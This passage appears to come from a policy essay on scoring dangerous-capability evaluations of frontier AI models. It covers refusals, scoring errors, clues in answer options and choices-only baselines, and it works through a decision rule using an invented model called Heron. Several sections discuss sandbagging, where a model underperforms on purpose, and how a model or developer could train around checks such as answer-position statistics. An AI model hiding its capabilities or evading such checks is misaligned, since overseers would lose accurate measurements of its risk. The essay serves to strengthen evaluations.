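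These rules, in the Code's Appendix 3, don't mention option order, clues in the options or a second answer format. A test with many shortcut questions arguably lacks internal validity, but a developer could read that term less strictly. No rule in the appendix specifically requires developers to search for such questions.

Before putting a model on the market, a developer must also send a report to the EU's AI Office. The report has to explain how the developer scored the tests and elicited the model, and how scores differ between settings. It must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five samples can easily miss scoring errors. If a program misreads 5% of replies, the chance that five random samples include one of them is only 23%.

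A falsely low score can reduce a developer's duties. Under the Code, a developer doesn't need independent evaluators for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. One condition is that the new model scores no higher on relevant lightweight tests. Suppose the earlier model scored 60% and never refused. The new one would score 66% if it answered every question, but it refuses 12% of them and scores 58%. It meets this condition even though it can answer more of the questions correctly. The developer must also follow the usual elicitation rules, allow a wide safety margin for measurement errors and know of no other reason to expect more risk, but these protections will work here only if someone counts the refusals.

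### Developers' own frameworks

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their own frameworks and can change them. Anthropic (2026) calls its policy a voluntary framework. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), 3.4, took effect on 8 July. It sets rules for what the company's Risk Reports contain, how outside reviewers are chosen, what they can access and what their reviews should contain. Reviewers could ask for a choices-only score or results with reordered options without waiting for Anthropic to rewrite the policy. On sandbagging, Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report at least lists hidden capabilities among its limitations.

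OpenAI's framework treats any one-time elicitation of a frontier model as a lower bound on its abilities, according to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. It combines "Scalable Evaluations", which take few resources, with rarer and more rigorous "Deep Dives". OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists sandbagging as a Research Category, which means the company is still developing threat models and tests for it and does not yet track it as it tracks biology and cybersecurity. These details may soon change, because eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was preparing another version.

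Google signed the EU Code, so the Code's rules on elicitation, sandbagging and reporting apply to its Gemini models alongside Google DeepMind's own Frontier Safety Framework. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' practices with the Code's elicitation rules. For Anthropic, it notes flexible token limits in cyber tests and results over five attempts in some weapons tests. It also covers Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, which are not on the Commission's list of signatories.

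GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes voluntary frameworks as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. A check that developers add to their frameworks could therefore later become a legal requirement.

### Guidance for testers and the STREAM standard

In January 2026, the American standards agency NIST published AI 800-2, a draft guide to choosing, running, analysing and reporting automated tests of language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the guide as preliminary and voluntary. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on the draft and adds more specific advice for outside evaluators.

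*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. It has 28 criteria, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer can get full marks for clearly reporting a badly flawed test.

| Text | Elicitation | Sandbagging | Scoring | Answer format | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | State of the art required | Developers must minimise the risk | Developers must report the method | No specific rule in Appendix 3 | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law |
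| International Network's guide | Detailed advice | Report signs that the model recognised the test | Check model judges against people | Consider whether the format reflects intended use | Voluntary |
| STREAM | Report methods, safeguards and limits | No criterion | Report the method and quality checks | Report the format and any changes to it | Voluntary |

Neither the International Network's guide nor STREAM asks developers to retest models with the answer options reordered or to report a score for models shown only the options, without the question. STREAM comes close by requiring developers to report results under alternative test conditions or state that they didn't try any. It also warns that multiple-choice questions may contain clues that models can learn to use.

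An invented example of one criterion uses a multiple-choice test on laboratory troubleshooting, on which novices with undergraduate science training score 60%. The developer treats a score below 60% as strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level skill, because the test is much easier than helping in a real laboratory. A score of 60% or more is only minor evidence of danger and leads to further testing. This rule deals sensibly with lucky guesses and clues, which can only raise a score. But refusals, scoring errors or sandbagging could push a capable model below 60%, and the developer would then rule out a skill that the model has.

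### Nine checks and their costs

The table lists nine checks that frameworks could require and the work each would take on a test with 300 four-option questions. One ordinary run of that test takes 300 replies.

| Check | Error it catches | Evidence that it helps | Extra replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals reported separately | Refusals mistaken for ignorance | Strong | None |
| Audit of extraction and judging | Replies marked wrongly | Strong | None |
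| Answer-position statistics and a below-floor test | Crude sandbagging, faulty scoring | Limited | None |
| Helpful-only model | Ability hidden by refusals | Strong | 300 |
| Choices-only baseline | Points gained from clues | Strong for WMDP, mixed elsewhere | 300 |
| Second answer format | Results that hold in only one format | Moderate | 300, plus judging |
| Balanced rotation and one repeat | Letter preference, unstable answers | Strong for small models, weak for the best ones | 1,200 |
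| Elicitation until gains level off | Poor prompts, small budgets | Strong for cyber tasks, moderate elsewhere | Varies |
| Fine-tuning | Ability that prompts don't bring out | Strong for models built to underperform | 300, plus training |

Developers should publish the number of right answers, wrong answers, refusals, unreadable replies and replies cut off by a limit, so that readers can calculate the score under any rule they prefer. A single percentage isn't enough, since GPT-6 Astra scored both 63% and 90% on the same test.

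**Extraction and judging.** Testers should read every reply that the scoring program rejected and a random sample of the rest. If they find no errors in a sample of n replies, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n, so 100 replies without errors make a rate above 3% unlikely. With a model judge, they should sample accepted and rejected answers separately, because wrongly accepted answers raise the score and wrongly rejected ones lower it. In McCaslin and colleagues' example of a model report, three microbiologists regrade a random 10% of the replies. These checks take people's time, but the benefit can be large, as it was in Gringras's trial with agent software.

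**Answer positions.** On a 300-question test with correct answers spread evenly across the letters, a model that picks letters without regard to the question gets 57 or fewer right less than 1% of the time. If a model scores that low, or its answers cluster on one letter, testers should look first for a fault in the scoring program and then for sandbagging. A normal result doesn't show that the model was honest, and nobody knows how often honest models would fail such a check on a very hard test. Frameworks should therefore treat a failed check only as a reason to investigate.

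**Testing a helpful-only model** shows how much refusals lowered the measured ability, but training a model to be helpful-only may also reduce its ability. McCaslin and colleagues mention an OpenAI model that scored higher on two chemical and biological tests with its safeguards than without them. Testers should run both versions and use the higher score when they claim that a model lacks a capability.

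**Choices-only baseline.** Testers should run this with the strongest model available, since it may find clues that weaker models miss. The result can replace the chance level in the usual correction for guessing:

corrected score = (score − choices-only score) / (1 − choices-only score)

If a model scores 70% on the full questions and 50% with only the options, its corrected score is 40%. This matches the earlier worked example, in which the model solved a third of the questions from clues. The formula assumes that clues are equally common in questions the model can answer from knowledge and those it can't, and that the model uses no subject knowledge when it sees only the options. The second assumption often fails, and the correction then removes real knowledge. Because this makes the corrected score too low, it is a bad basis for claiming that a model isn't dangerous, though a cautious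 one for claiming that it is.

The main expense of adding a second answer format is human work. Experts have to rewrite questions that make sense only with options, and people have to answer the new version to provide a threshold. Removing the options clearly changes scores, but few experiments have compared frontier models on the same hazardous-knowledge questions in two formats. An open-ended version isn't always harder. According to McCaslin and colleagues, some test designers found multiple-response questions more challenging, perhaps because strong writing can make up for limited knowledge in an open answer.

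**Rotation.** Frameworks should require a balanced answer key for all single-choice tests, since it requires no extra testing. Full rotation with one repeat is the least valuable of the nine checks for frontier models, because reordering the answer options barely changes their total scores. Frameworks could require it only for small models and for scores within about five points of a threshold.

UK AISI cites research in which better elicitation improved performance as much as training with 5 to 20 times more compute. To check whether gains have levelled off, testers can keep doubling the token budget until the score stops rising. All the runs together use less than twice as many tokens as the largest one, because each run uses half as many as the next. On agent tasks, a single long run may be enough, since testers can see in the logs how many tokens each success took.

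Fine-tuning is the best available check for hidden ability, as Taylor and colleagues' experiment showed, but it requires experts to write good examples. It is worth doing when a developer would release a model with weaker safeguards because of a low score. A developer that will apply the stricter safeguards regardless of the score can skip this step.

The International Network's guide does not specify which practices evaluators with little money should prioritize. For question-based tests, these evaluators should start with the three checks that need no extra replies, then test a helpful-only model and run the choices-only baseline. These five checks catch some of the largest errors at little cost.

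### Access and disclosure for outside evaluators

The Code requires independent outside evaluators for each systemic risk unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or the developer can't find qualified evaluators. The evaluators must get adequate access, information and time, and the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. Access has often been much shorter. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. SecureBio had 22 days with GPT-6.2 Astra, or about 16 business days.

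Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, evaluators can send prompts and read the replies, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible answers. White-box access includes all internal signals and the ability to fine-tune the model.

Most of the nine checks need only black-box access, if evaluators get a helpful-only version of the model and can send enough prompts. Grey-box access lets evaluators see how confident the model was in its answer and correct for a preference for certain answer letters without asking every question with the options in several orders. Fine-tuning requires white-box access or a service that lets evaluators train the model without receiving its weights.

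Wider access carries risks, because answer probabilities can help outsiders work out a model's size and a helpful-only version would be useful to an attacker. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage these risks with measures common in other industries, such as temporary accounts, activity logs and confidentiality agreements. Evaluators also need to protect their questions, because a developer that stores them could later train on them. The Code bans storing or analysing evaluators' inputs and outputs without permission. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), Anthropic gives outside testers access with no data retention.

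Besides access, evaluators need to know what they are testing. The developer should tell them the exact version of the model, the active safeguards, and any limits that weaken answers without a visible refusal, like those in Claude Fable 5. The International Network's guide adds that a provider may serve a model in a degraded state, for example because of compression or a faulty prompt template. Evaluators can catch this by comparing a few early results with the developer's own scores, but only if the developer has disclosed those scores and the settings it used.

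For a private test, the developer should either publish the choices-only score or let an outside evaluator measure it. Neither option requires releasing hazardous questions. Under STREAM, a developer can withhold sensitive details from a public report if it shares them with an independent body that confirms this in the report.

### A decision rule for scores near a threshold

Developers use test scores to support two kinds of claim, and a format artifact that is harmless for one can undermine the other. To claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability, a developer should use the highest credible score, because the dangerous error is a score that is too low. If the claim is that danger has risen, the main problem is that clues and guessing can inflate the score, so the developer should use one corrected for both.

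A threshold must come from people who answered in the same format, because 60% with four options means something different from 60% on open questions. Let S be the model's score in a format, T the threshold for that format and SE the standard error. The rule has three outcomes:

1. The developer may claim inability only if S + 1.645 × SE is below T in every format with a credible score.
2. It may claim that the model has reached the level of concern if S − 1.645 × SE is above T for a shortcut-corrected score, such as one from short answers.
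3. In all other cases the result is unresolved, and the developer applies the stricter safeguards until better tests settle the question.

The factor 1.645 gives a one-sided 95% limit. A score is credible if testers have audited the scoring, used questions they did not tune on, and found no leak of the answers, such as worked examples that always have the same correct letter. Ordinary clues in the options don't disqualify a score, because testers can't fully separate the use of such clues from knowledge.

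Requiring a model to pass in every format is the same as judging it by its highest score relative to each format's threshold. The correction also matters when a developer compares a new model with an old one, because a model that is only better at spotting clues gets a higher raw score without being more dangerous.

### The rule applied to an invented model

Suppose a developer tests a new model, Heron, on 300 biology questions held out from tuning. Based on experts' performance, the threshold is 60% when the questions have four answer options and 45% when they require short answers.

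| Set-up | Four options | Short answers |
|---|---|---|
| Released version, first scoring | 55% | Not tested |
| Released version, scoring errors fixed | 56% | Not tested |
| Helpful-only version | 64% | 40% |
| Helpful-only version with search and a larger token budget | 66% | 44% |
| Threshold | 60% | 45% |

The developer could have claimed from the first result alone that Heron lacked the capability, because the standard error of 2.9 points puts the upper limit at 59.7%, just below the threshold. But Heron refused 12% of the questions, and the scoring program missed 3% of Heron's answers.

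The developer can't claim that Heron lacks the capability, because its best four-option score is 66%. The short answers don't support that claim either, because their upper limit is 49%. The developer also can't claim that Heron has reached the level of concern. Heron scored 40% when it saw only the options, so its corrected four-option score is (66 − 40)/(100 − 40), or 43%. Both this and the short-answer score of 44% are below 45%, even before allowing for uncertainty. The result is unresolved, so Heron gets the stricter safeguards for now.

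The developer then fine-tunes Heron on expert answers to other questions of the same kind. If the short-answer score rises to 52%, its lower limit is 47%, and the developer should conclude that Heron has reached the level of concern. If the score stays at 44%, asking more questions is unlikely to help, because separating 44% from 45% with this rule would take about 6,700 questions. The developer would need a different kind of evidence, such as a trial with people, or could keep the safeguards.

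Even after fine-tuning, a weaker model might score at most 50% with four options and 33% with short answers. The upper limits would be 55% and 37%, both below their thresholds. The developer could then claim that the model lacks the capability when attackers have the tools, budget and training methods used in the tests.

### Objections to the checks and the rule

The most obvious objection to these checks is the amount of computing they require. Suppose Heron's developer runs the released version once, the helpful-only version in four orders with one repeat, the choices-only test and the short-answer version. That takes 2,400 replies instead of 300. At 10,000 tokens per reply, the total is 24 million tokens, less than half of what UK AISI allows for a single attempt at some cyber tasks. The computing required is therefore a poor reason to skip these checks, although larger token budgets and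 fine-tuning would add to the total.

Delay is a more serious problem, because experts need weeks to rewrite questions, answer them and grade replies. Developers can do most of this before the model exists and reuse the results for later models. Fine-tuning has to wait for the model, but developers can practise on an earlier version. A developer in a hurry can also apply the safeguards without first proving that they are needed.

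Some developers may use multiple choice only as a first screen to decide which models need better tests. Clues in the answer choices then do little harm, because a model with an inflated score is just tested further. But a model whose score is too low gets no further testing. Under the Code, developers can run lighter tests during development that don't meet the standards of Appendix 3, so a poorly designed screen could miss a jump in ability for months. A screen can omit the choices-only baseline and the second format, but it still needs the checks for refusals and scoring errors, and ideally a helpful-only model.

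Developers can also train models to pass a fixed list of checks. A company could teach its models to spread wrong answers evenly over the answer letters, or to handle the two formats named in its framework. A sandbagging model might learn to avoid the signs that the checks are meant to detect. STREAM calls for specific details instead of general assurances, to discourage superficial compliance. The Code avoids a fixed list by requiring the state of the art, but developers can disagree about what that includes.

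A framework could combine the two approaches by listing the errors developers must rule out, making the nine checks the default, and letting outside evaluators choose some questions and formats that the developer doesn't know in advance. Position statistics are the easiest check to defeat. Fine-tuning is harder to defeat because it doesn't depend on noticing anything odd in the answers.

The highest score could also be partly due to chance, so testers should choose the best set-up on tuning questions and then measure it on new ones. Statistical models can also help. NIST's report AI 800-3 uses one to analyse 22 frontier models' results on three tests. This statistical model separates the sources of variation in the scores and estimates each question's difficulty, and it often measures uncertainty more precisely than current methods.

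Even with new questions, each added format makes noise more likely to block a correct inability claim. Suppose a model's true score is 10 points below the threshold in each format, with a standard error of 3 points. Noise would block the claim about 5% of the time with one format and 17% with four. The second figure would probably be lower in practice, because formats that share questions tend to have correlated errors. If the claim is blocked, the developer can repeat the test on new questions, as long as it decides beforehand how many repeats to allow and pools all the results. Otherwise, it could keep testing until it got a low score by chance.
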